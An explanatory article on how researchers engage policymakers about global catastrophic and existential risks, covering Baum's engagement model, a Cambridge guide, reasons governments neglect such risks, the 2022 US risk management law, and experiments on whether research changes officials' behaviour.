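# Stakeholder engagement in existential risk policy: reaching policymakers and audiences across politics and the professions

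## What is stakeholder engagement in work on catastrophic risk?

Stakeholder engagement is two-way work between people who study a risk and people whose decisions raise or lower it. A stakeholder is anyone who makes or influences a decision that affects the risk, or who is affected by the result. Researchers doing this work try to learn what stakeholders want and what limits they work under, then look for risk-reducing measures that stakeholders are willing to carry out.

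A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would severely harm humanity on a global scale. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and runaway AI. Writers disagree about how much harm counts as severe. In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) cite one definition that requires the death of a quarter of the human population and another that sets the minimum somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths. They consider both cut-offs arbitrary. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This definition goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Existential Risk* restates it. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if civilisation later recovered.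 The difference hardly matters to a diplomat trying to prevent the war, since nobody can know beforehand whether the survivors would recover.

Engagement overlaps with publishing research and with advocacy, but it helps to distinguish the three. Researchers who publish a finding make it available to officials but leave it to them whether to read it. Advocates try to persuade others to support a particular position or measure. For example, ControlAI campaigns among lawmakers about superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability at virtually all intellectual tasks). *Best practices already exist*, a 2026 essay, credits a ControlAI staff member with getting a cross-party group of Canadian MPs on record. Advocacy can be part of engagement, but an advocate may have chosen the measure in advance and doesn't need to listen.

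### Baum's model of engagement

In 2011, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small nonprofit think tank in the United States. Four years later, Baum took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. One participant asked how the findings of risk analysis turn into policy. Baum (2015), in *I am Seth Baum, AMA!*, answered that there was little point in doing the analysis unless its findings had a way to become policy.

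For ordinary risks the path exists already: governments and companies employ analysts whose work feeds straight into decisions. Global catastrophes are harder, because companies cannot make money from preventing them. Baum had tried to talk people in the insurance industry into covering such risks and had become fairly sure that it could not be done. Governments were friendlier, having no need of a profit. His advice was to get as close to the decisions as possible, and it amounts to a loop:

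1. Analyse the risk and the actions that might reduce it.
2. Meet the people who take part in the decisions, and build relations with them.
3. Learn their motives, and what they have the freedom to do differently.
4. Find risk reductions that fit into their decisions on terms they accept.
5. Take what they have said back to the analysis and revise it.

Under this model, someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI meets AI researchers and their funders, asks what they could do, and listens to what they are or are not willing to do. Returning to the analysis afterward matters because, in Baum's experience, some of the best ways to reduce a risk do not follow from the first analysis.

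By then, GCRI had done most of its engagement on nuclear weapons. Baum was spending time at the United Nations, getting to know diplomats and activists and learning how they saw the issues. He gave talks there on the risk of nuclear war, though he thought "much of the best stuff is in private conversations along the way". He was proudest of this work. He described the access he had gained, but named no decision that a diplomat had made differently because of it.

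Politics came up only in passing, when Baum observed that the risk of totalitarianism (rule that seeks to control all of public and private life and permits no organised opposition) resonates with some conservatives who might otherwise dismiss talk of global catastrophe as alarmist. Conservatives are people who identify with the political right, a group that partly overlaps with Republicans in the United States.

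Baum and Barrett later gave stakeholders a place in the arithmetic of risk reduction. They score an action *a* by its expected cost-effectiveness:

ECE(*a*) = X × [P(0) − P(*a*)] / C(*a*)

P(0) is the probability of global catastrophe if nobody takes the action, and P(*a*) is the probability if somebody does. C(*a*) is the cost of the action, and X is the severity of the catastrophe. X is the same for every action, so it drops out when one compares two of them, but this means the formula treats all global catastrophes as equally bad. Choosing the best set of actions for a given budget is then a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

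What stakeholders tell the analyst can change which actions the analyst recommends. If an agency cannot take an action, for institutional or cultural reasons, the analyst rules it out. If the agency could act but would rather not, the cost of the action, C(*a*), rises by whatever it costs to persuade the agency. Suppose that action A would cut the probability of catastrophe by 4 in 100,000 for $10 million, and action B by 1 in 100,000 for $5 million. An analyst who hadn't consulted officials would recommend A, because it reduces risk twice as much per dollar. But if officials dislike A, and persuading them would cost another $30 million, A reduces risk only half as much per dollar as B.

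Which people to meet depends on the risk. In *AMA Seth Baum Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*, a later question session, Baum judged that a few well-placed individuals can make the most difference on nuclear weapons, since the president of the United States has sole authority to order a launch. He saw climate change as the opposite case. Emissions come from many countries and every part of the economy, so reductions must come from them too, and a few people could not achieve those reductions on their own.

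### Attaching risk reduction to existing aims

Sometimes giving decision makers the findings is enough. Mikhail Gorbachev reported that research on nuclear winter, the loss of sunlight that smoke from burning cities could cause, influenced him to act against nuclear risk. Baum and Barrett, who cite this case, add that the astronomer Carl Sagan was publicising the research at the height of his fame. They also say that this direct approach often fails, because the audience may not share the ethics behind the research or may have cultural, political or economic reasons for not wanting to hear it.

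The ethical argument is usually some version of what Baum calls the far future argument. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would also take away whatever people might have achieved over the following millions or billions of years, so preventing it has enormous value. Baum agrees, but in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (*Futures*, 2015) he examines how far the argument is needed in practice, given that many people do not accept it. In one survey he cites, respondents discounted lives saved 20 years later at 25% a year, and lives saved 100 years later at 8% a year. Compounded, those rates make one life saved today worth about 87 saved in 20 years, or 2,200 saved in a century. At such rates, people would have almost no concern for those living a million years from now.

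Baum claims that most of the risk can still be reduced. He reviews eight categories of catastrophe, from environmental change to encounters with extraterrestrials, and finds that almost all of the catastrophes could happen in the near future. The exceptions are certain astronomical events, such as the death of all stars, and the consequences of messages to very distant civilisations. People who care only about the generations now alive therefore have a reason to act against all the others. That reason is weaker when the danger is several decades away, so Baum adds two techniques from other fields.

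Disaster managers developed mainstreaming, which means building a measure into something people already do. A town that would never draw up a hurricane plan may accept storm surge protection as part of its ordinary urban planning. Climate policy supplied the idea of a co-benefit, a gain unrelated to the catastrophe. Efficient buildings save their owners money and cycling keeps people healthy, so someone indifferent to the climate may still cut emissions. In 2018, when superintelligence was a fringe topic in policy circles, Baum and Barrett proposed raising it in conversations about jobs lost to automation, which politicians already cared about.

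Space programmes are Baum's most instructive example, because he changed his mind about them. He had thought them far too expensive as a way to protect humanity, but his colleague Jacob Haqq-Misra pointed out that governments may run them anyway for political, scientific and economic reasons. A refuge where people could outlast a disaster on Earth looks much less extravagant as an addition to a mission that someone else has already decided to fly than as a separate project. Baum called this "piggyback" in the 2015 question session.

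Baum lists measures that perhaps only the far future could justify, including a high carbon tax, immediate nuclear disarmament, a permanent blockade of island nations to keep out disease, and giving up a technology such as AI along with its benefits. He would still start with other measures. He observes that economists had spent decades calculating the optimal carbon tax while the actual tax stayed at zero in most of the world.

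Baum estimates that these easier routes can reach "probably a large majority" of the total risk, but this is a judgement from a survey of examples. He did not quantify the risks or the measures, and left that for future work. The more an action benefits the people who would take it, the more likely they are to take it without prompting, and the less a risk researcher adds by recommending it. This kind of engagement is therefore most useful where stakeholders would benefit but nobody has noticed, or where a small change to an existing plan would greatly reduce the risk.

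### The Cambridge guide for researchers

Baum says little about what to do once the meeting has been arranged. In July 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, published a how-to guide for academics, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*. To write it, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes surveyed nine CSER experts, interviewed six, held a focus group with 26, and spoke to one policymaker and one broker between science and policy. Rios-Rojas, Richards and colleagues later turned the guide into a book chapter, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*.

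The guide sorts stakeholders into the public sector, business and civil society, which includes charities, trade unions, faith groups and political parties. It also says engagement should start at the outset of research, not after publication. Researchers should ask policymakers what research would help them and design the study accordingly.

The guide's case on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, is the closest of its six to Baum's loop. CSER researchers identified a weak point in the negotiations and asked a specialist in the process what they could realistically achieve. They talked with the participants about their expectations, then brought them together in a workshop where each spoke for five minutes and nobody could later attribute remarks to a speaker. They wrote up the results separately for different readers and submitted a report to the convention.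 In other cases, CSER staff answered a House of Lords call for evidence on AI, gave expert advice to the Cabinet Office, and helped intergovernmental organisations design systems for spotting future problems.

The remaining two cases look more like campaigning. To create a bill and to set up a cross-party parliamentary group, researchers kept a database of parliamentarians' interests and histories and sent each a cold email adapted from a template. Rios Rojas and colleagues list campaigning and lobbying among the skills for this work, but also say that the centre still needs to settle where providing information ends and advocacy begins. CSER credits its "research and lobbying activity" in its own statement of its impact. The distinction between engagement and advocacy is clear enough as a definition, but people who do this work often move between the two, sometimes within one project.

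Many of the skills the guide lists are unglamorous: listening, managing a project, answering quickly, knowing parliamentary procedure, and framing a proposal so that it is palatable. The guide also advises academics who give officials an estimated probability to say that it is an estimate, in case officials take it for the result of a quantitative analysis. Academics who want more money for one thing might suggest what could get less. In meetings with politicians, it helps to show that a recommendation will not lose them votes. The work has drawbacks for researchers, who give up research time, may see their advice go unused, and will find that applications for academic jobs have a space for publications but not for policy work.

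The guide provides little evidence that engagement works. Its authors chose cases they regarded as successes and relied almost entirely on colleagues' accounts of them; even the one policymaker among their sources was affiliated with CSER. Their checklist rightly includes the question of whether the same change would have happened without the researchers, but the case descriptions do not answer it.

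### What GCRI and CSER do now

CSER still works to connect research and government. In April 2026 it was hiring for Evidence Exchange, a publicly funded programme that helps civil servants find research and training. The post, advertised by the University of Cambridge as *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)*, is funded until July 2029. The centre has a new director, S. M. Amadae, and helped to launch an open course on nuclear weapons that the university announced in May 2026.

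GCRI had five people at its peak in 2021 and 2022. When Barrett left for the Department of Homeland Security in late 2024, Baum became the only member of the core team. The institute considered disbanding, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024), but it has continued to operate, with research on AI, war and, since 2025, American democracy.

That last subject has led Baum to criticise his own model. In a July 2026 letter on his website, Baum (2026) writes that he and his colleagues mostly gave politically neutral advice directly to government officials. He now thinks this excluded ordinary citizens and left nobody strong enough to push back when officials went wrong. He wants experts to help organise citizens instead. He cites the 1980s movement for nuclear arms control, and climate campaigners who failed with a narrow insider strategy in the 2010s but succeeded after they turned to the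 grassroots. By the definitions above, this approach moves GCRI some way from engagement towards advocacy. Baum accepts that mobilised citizens can also be mistaken, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.

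## Why do governments neglect catastrophic risks unless someone presses the case?

Before 2020, many governments, including New Zealand's, had pandemic plans designed for influenza, although scientists had warned about coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) calls Covid-19 a "black elephant", a catastrophe that experts widely predict but governments ignore. Ignorance therefore explains only part of the neglect, and much of the rest depends on who pays for prevention, who benefits, and when.

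### Who pays and who benefits

Preventing a global catastrophe is a global public good, because everyone benefits and people who paid nothing can't be excluded. Suppose the United States alone pays for a system that detects new pandemics early and saves lives evenly across the world. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so about 96% of the benefit goes to other countries. If New Zealand paid, it would get less than 0.1% of the benefit. Each government therefore has a reason to spend less than the protection is worth to humanity, and to hope that another government will pay. Boyd and Wilson add that most extreme risks have no coordinated global approach that might get governments to share the cost.

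Companies do not make up for this neglect. An insurer can pay for a burnt house because most of its other customers' houses are still standing. In a global catastrophe everyone would claim at once, and the insurer might not survive either. This is consistent with Baum's failure to interest the industry. Some companies and laboratories gain from work that raises the risk. A laboratory that publishes a method for making a dangerous virus does not pay for the pandemic that might follow. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and some have proposed taxes or limits on such research.

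### Disasters nobody has lived through

When fishermen empty a shared fishing ground, they suffer for it and may then agree on quotas. Economists call this overfishing a tragedy of the commons, and societies have often learned from experience how to prevent it. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that rare catastrophes are different because people cannot learn from an event that has never happened, or that would leave nobody to learn from it. Wiener considers this the best argument for acting in advance. He considers uncertainty a weaker argument, because a government that is unsure about a survivable danger can wait, watch and correct its mistakes.

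Boyd and Wilson, drawing on Wiener, describe some of the mechanisms behind this neglect. One is unavailability. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and there are no examples of these catastrophes. Another is mass numbing, in which concern doesn't grow with the number of deaths, so a million anonymous victims may move people less than one whose name they know. A third is under-deterrence, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain someone whose mistake would also destroy the courts.

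Wiener also finds that people tend to worry more than experts do about dangers they have seen, but less than experts do about rare catastrophes. A politician who waits for public alarm may therefore never act. Wiener does not conclude that governments should do whatever worried experts ask, because a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might prevent extreme warming, but temperatures could jump if the spraying suddenly stopped.

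Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Governments had been through SARS and several influenza pandemics before Covid-19, and most were still unprepared.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters or only for helping afterwards. They combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes for nearly all of the 3,141 counties in the United States, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief consisted mostly of payments to people whom a disaster had hit, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for hurricanes. For each county they added up the spending in the three years before an election and estimated this equation:

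vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

The county effect controls for permanent features of a county, such as a location on a flood plain or a long habit of voting Republican, and the year effect controls for anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The equation shows whether the president's party did better than usual in counties where the government had spent more than usual. It measures damage and spending per resident, on a logarithmic scale.

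Healy and Malhotra estimated a coefficient of 0.454 for relief, clearly distinguishable from zero. A county that received $10 of relief per resident instead of $1 gave the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote, which works out to roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The coefficient for preparedness was −0.136, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Presidents also sent more relief to counties that had supported them in the previous election, which could by itself have linked relief to votes, but the equation controls for that earlier support.

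Preparedness nevertheless saved much more than it cost. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle and preparedness spending averaged $670 million per two cycles, so each extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of damage when later cycles are included, assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year. This is an average, and the next dollar would probably prevent somewhat less, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

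Relief spending won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for collective work such as clearing debris. Preparedness almost always takes the collective form, as would nearly any measure against a global catastrophe. Voters' short memories do not explain the data well. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, for which the incumbent could claim all the credit.

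A disaster can change voters' priorities, but perhaps not for long. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should put prevention first, while 20% chose relief. Prevention had a clear majority even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. Arguments for the other side moved respondents only slightly, and respondents favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. The respondents came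 from an online panel, not a random sample, but Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that these passed as often as other measures.

The two studies can both be right. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, and voters cannot reward a levee they have never heard of. Television crews film flood rescues but seldom the drainage work that prevents floods. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage and could not test this explanation, but they report a suggestive case. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. The Democrats, who then held the presidency, gained about 1.9% more there between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. Other differences between those communities and the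 rest of the country might explain the gain.

Politicians may also misread their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparation. If so, a researcher who shows legislators evidence of public support could change how they weigh preparation without having to persuade voters. All this evidence concerns floods, storms and epidemics, which voters can picture, and support for work on less familiar risks could be weaker.

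### Short terms and divided agencies

If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, a president who does nothing about it has a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term before it happens. A president who spends money to prevent it bears the cost immediately and will probably have nothing to show for it. Even for ordinary disasters, Healy and Malhotra's estimates imply that about half the benefit of preparedness arrives after the first election cycle. Boyd and Wilson point out that short election cycles also threaten plans already under way, because a new government can drop them.

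The permanent civil service could take a longer view, but its responsibilities are divided among departments. Departments are busy with daily work, each considers its own risks important, and nobody has the job of comparing them. Some threats belong to no department. Boyd and Wilson complain that in 2021 the British government's public register of national risks included nuclear attack but left out nuclear winter, and mentioned AI once, in passing. New Zealand's register reportedly covered 42 risks, but the government kept it secret, so outsiders could not check what was missing.

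Organising by hazard also makes some good measures look worse than they are. Nuclear war, an asteroid impact and a supervolcano could each block sunlight and ruin harvests, and food reserves would help after any of them. A department responsible for only one of these hazards will count only part of the benefit. Boyd and Wilson want a central body, independent of party politics, to assess extreme risks together and be accountable for them.

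### What policymakers told Nathan and Hyams

Most of these explanations come from scholars looking at government from outside. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021), political scientists at the University of Warwick, interviewed 16 people inside government or close to it. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for civil society groups or companies. All of them dealt with the governance of AI or biotechnology, though not always with catastrophic threats. Nathan and Hyams began with contacts they trusted and asked them to suggest others, which gave them access to some very senior people.

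The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. Interviewees answered open questions about their work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current arrangements deal with those dangers, what stands in the way, and what role democratic processes should play. With no hypothesis to test, Nathan and Hyams labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into four themes, which they called scepticism, realism, influence and governance outside government.

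Hardly anyone thought the existing arrangements were adequate. A United Nations specialist in health security said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Someone who had written AI policy was unsure what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. In late 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic, a senior government adviser feared that the world would take pandemics seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 11.

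The interviewees' explanations largely match those of the scholars. When a good is scarce, a government that produces it will serve its own citizens first. International civil servants attend to the mandates that member states give them, to the news, and to rival agencies competing for budgets. Public health bodies struggle to get steady funding because politicians regard each emergency as an unpredictable exception. The director of a non-governmental organisation worried that one country's safety rules might send businesses to another. But some interviewees did not think power and money explained everything. One thought lawmakers' lack of "bandwidth" mattered as much, and compared them to single parents with three jobs.

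Several interviewees also distrusted ambitious schemes. After seeing too many turf battles, the health security specialist had concluded that "no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work". None spontaneously proposed a commissioner for future generations or anything similar, although academics often do. They put more hope in codes of conduct, professional norms, funders and investors, and in bringing scientists and regulators together outside formal government. Those who dealt with specific problems every day were the most likely to turn the conversation from distant threats to the next practical step.

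The interviewees were more hopeful about what one official can do, particularly by choosing words carefully. A health ministry that asks the treasury to fund "preparedness" struggles because the term has no standard meaning in a budget. One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders, and preferred "tail end risk mitigation". Another looked forward to being able to mention existential risk to a four-star general without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". Timing matters too, because an issue can rarely be shifted once political sides have formed on it.

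One interviewee, who worked to influence legislators, persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that part of this subject deserved attention, though the member did not much care about it. The interviewee helped the aide make a small change to the wording of a directive, which committed a significant sum to research on ethics. This is close to the kind of engagement Baum recommends.

Nathan and Hyams conclude from such accounts that governments sometimes neglect catastrophic risks almost by accident, because no department is responsible for an issue or because the agenda is crowded. A well-placed person or better wording can then get the issue back on the agenda. In other cases the neglect serves someone's interests, as when states compete for military or economic advantage, or when politicians risk losing elections by spending on the distant future. Talking privately to an aide will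 not change that, which would take wider support from politicians or voters. The phrase "global catastrophic risk" puts off some officials, but it might help to raise public awareness in these cases.

Sixteen people found through personal contacts cannot represent all policymakers, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim that they do. The accounts of influence deserve particular caution because the interviewees were describing their own successes. Perhaps unsurprisingly, the interviewees named no obstacles at the level of individual officials.

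### What is a small cut in risk worth?

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley are associated with an argument that spending more on catastrophic risks would be worth it to the people governments serve, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments use for road safety, is enough to show this. If the argument is right, governments must neglect these risks for some reason other than the spending not being worthwhile.

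The analysis depends on the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US government uses a figure of about that size. Now suppose that some measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States by 0.1 percentage points:

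330 million people × 0.001 = 330,000 expected deaths averted

330,000 × $10 million = $3.3 trillion

That is $10,000 per American, not counting the value to people in other countries or to anyone not yet born. People can value the measure highly without accepting the far future argument or even caring about foreigners. The public good problem also looks less serious for a large country, because Americans' small share of the world's benefit could still far exceed the cost.

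However, the calculation assumes its most important number, the reduction in risk, which is P(0) − P(*a*) in Baum and Barrett's formula. It shows what a cut of 0.1 percentage points would be worth, but not whether any measure would achieve one. A $10 billion programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about three in a million, but nobody can measure a change that small in the probability of an event that has never happened, so a useless programme could look the same as an excellent one for decades.

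Agencies developed the figure of $10 million per life to choose between modest safety measures, and critics doubt that it applies to a national catastrophe. What people would pay to remove a tiny risk does not show that the country would give up $3.3 trillion, roughly a tenth of its yearly output. But the argument would still hold at $1 million per life, because the same cut in risk would be worth $330 billion.

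### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

On 23 June 2022, Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, introduced a bill on global catastrophic risk with Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan. LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists two more sponsors, the Republican John Cornyn of Texas and the Democrat Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire. According to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the bill would have required the president to set up a committee drawn from many agencies and send Congress a detailed assessment of catastrophic and existential risks. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced a version in the House in July.

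Neither version passed on its own. Peters reported the Senate bill out of committee, with an amendment, on 13 December, weeks before that Congress ended. Its supporters got a revised text into the huge annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 23 December. Baum's idea of piggybacking works for legislation too. Portman was about to retire from the Senate, so he could not have been hoping to win votes at the next election.

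The final law gave the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA a year to coordinate an assessment, and requires them to produce another every ten years. The U.S. Code also requires the secretary to consult experts regularly on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies. The secretary must then add an annex to the federal government's emergency plans, with a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe. Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the Act counts only human extinction as an existential risk. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would not qualify, although many researchers in the field would include it.

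These duties address several of the problems described above. They make named officials responsible, require different hazards to be considered together, and set a timetable longer than any presidential term. But senators from both parties could support a study and a plan without voting for a tax, a ban or a large programme, so the Act is weak evidence that Congress would pay for prevention.

The department's science directorate and FEMA commissioned the assessment from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, runs for the government. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), came out at the end of October, about ten months late. It summarises what is known about AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe changes to the climate, nuclear war, severe pandemics (natural or engineered)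 and supervolcanoes. It treats international cooperation as crucial, as one would expect if protection is a global public good.

Donald Trump began his second term less than three months later, and on its fourth day he called for dissolving FEMA in its current form (Congressional Research Service, *The FEMA Act of 2025*, 2026). In recent years the agency has also reported staff shortages and too little money for disasters. In May 2026 a council that Trump had appointed issued its final recommendations for FEMA. Both the recommendations and a reform bill before Congress would shift more of the agency's work to the states. In late September FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum on the agency's scope that essentially redefines emergency management, according to *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission* (Gardner, 2026).

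None of this repealed the 2022 Act, and the duty to prepare the annex still stands. There is no clear public sign that the department has written it. The next assessment is not due until the 2030s.

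## Does contact with officials change what they do?

Uptake is how far an audience moves from hearing of a risk to believing it, speaking about it and acting on it. People who brief officials mostly count meetings and signatures, which come early in that process. A few researchers have used controlled experiments to test the effects of contact with officials, on subjects such as tax letters and child welfare. ControlAI, a campaign group, has briefed hundreds of legislators on the existential risk from superintelligence, but without a control group.

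### Four levels of uptake

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay that makes the case for moving effort from research to advocacy, sets out four levels through which a policymaker might pass:

- Level 0, aware: knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1, convinced: believes that AI poses an existential risk.
- Level 2, engaged: actively pushes for measures against it.
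- Level 3, champion: keeps pushing even at some cost, or alone.

The essay's author runs CeSIA, a think tank that does this kind of work, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The author roughly estimates that at least a third of the policymakers encountered in international forums had not reached Level 0. National legislatures are somewhat further along. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, had spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) or about loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The author places those remarks at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at Level 3.

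The author also writes that the number of such members has doubled about every five and a half months, from a handful in early 2023. These figures are inconsistent, because growing from five members to 40 takes three doublings, and three doublings in about 40 months is one every 13 months.

People's public statements are an imperfect guide to how convinced they are of the risks from AI. The author and colleagues searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance, and found the word "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader who looked for the idea instead of the exact words found concerns about loss of control in about 7%. Some organisations leave the subject out on purpose. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which the author now regrets. Officials may likewise be convinced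 of the risks without saying so publicly.

People also do not have to move through the levels in order. A minister can push for a measure that reduces a risk without believing in the risk, and Baum's advice to attach risk reduction to existing aims depends on this.

### What Brazilian mayors did with research findings

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. In the first, which tested beliefs, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then give up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to see the result of a real study. Before deciding, they knew only where the study had taken place and how many children had taken part. On average they offered tickets worth about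 $36, and they offered more for large studies.

After seeing a study's result, officials moved their own estimates about 31% of the way towards it. Someone who expected a gain of 10 points and read of a gain of 20 would end up near 13. About a quarter did not change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials gave more weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

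Mayors could change their minds on a tablet without having to act, so the second experiment looked at what they did. In late 2016 the confederation held a convention in Brasília for mayors about to begin a term. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor showed a template and presented the findings of several trials, and the mayors left with a short printed brief. Of those invited, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns and asked whether they sent reminders.

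The mayors who came may have been keener on new ideas than those who stayed away, so a simple comparison between the two would mislead. Hjort and colleagues used the random invitation instead:

effect of attending = (adoption among invited − adoption among uninvited) ÷ (attendance among invited − attendance among uninvited)

By this method, attending raised the chance that a town sent reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 32% of towns in the uninvited group. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a plausible range from about zero to 21. It also applies only to mayors who attended. Inviting a mayor raised adoption by about 4 points, because most of those invited did not attend. The information spread inside town halls, where tax officials also gave more accurate estimates of how well the letters work.

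Reminder letters were an unusually easy policy to adopt. They cost little, offend hardly anyone and bring in revenue that mayors want, and several trials had already measured their effect. Few measures against a global catastrophe have any of these advantages, and no trial can show that such a measure prevented an extinction.

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer's sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen. The essay on political will describes this screening as relatively cheap and long advocated. The American government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it was still not compulsory in mid-2026. Officials in Washington had the information, so a lack of information does not explain the delay. Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked just as well on the mayors.

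### Research in congressional bills

The trial most like Baum's loop took place in the US Congress in 2019. Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. Staff of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration asked each office in the first group what it was working on in child and family policy and what evidence would help. They matched the office with researchers who knew the subject, trained them in how Congress works, and arranged meetings. An office could then ask for a fact sheet, a briefing, testimony or comments on a draft bill. Nobody lobbied for a particular measure. The other offices received research material that was already public.

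Over the next six months, 23% more of the offices in the first group introduced child and family bills with language about research, and 21% fewer introduced such bills without it. The groups had not differed in the six months before. In a survey, the assisted offices rated research 7% more valuable for understanding an issue, but no more valuable for shaping a policy directly or for defending or attacking an existing proposal.

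This is a real but modest change in behaviour. Coders counted a bill if it cited a study, reported a statistic or merely called for more research. The bills may have become better informed, or they may only have mentioned research more often, and Crowley and colleagues do not report whether more of them became law. The effect on the researchers was clearer. Crowley and colleagues also randomly assigned 226 researchers to the programme or to standard training alone. Those who received only standard training did less policy work as the trial went on, while those in the programme kept it up.

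The method depends on offices already doing work that research can help with. In this trial, 92% of the offices introduced at least one child and family bill within six months. Very few would have been drafting anything on engineered pandemics or superintelligence. The method should therefore suit a typical member of Congress less well than officials who already have a duty to think about catastrophes, such as those who must write the assessments under the 2022 Act.

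### Who gets the meeting

Officials have to agree to a meeting before it can change what they do. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment on whether they are more likely to agree when told that the visitors are campaign donors. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation, was requesting meetings with members of the House of Representatives to ask them to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. Kalla and Broockman sorted 191 representatives of one party into groups of three similar members and picked one from each group at random. That member's office received an email saying that local campaign donors wanted a meeting, while the other two offices received the same email with "local constituents" in place of donors. All the prospective visitors had in fact donated to campaigns, though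 not necessarily to that representative's.

Of the 64 offices told that the people requesting a meeting were donors, 12 (18.8%) offered one with the representative or a senior aide, compared with seven (5.5%) of the 127 told they were constituents. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Five representatives (7.8%) met the donors and three (2.4%) met the constituents, but this difference is less certain because the numbers are so small. Donors had no clear advantage in getting a meeting with anyone from the office, since 48% of offices offered one to donors and 43% offered one to constituents.

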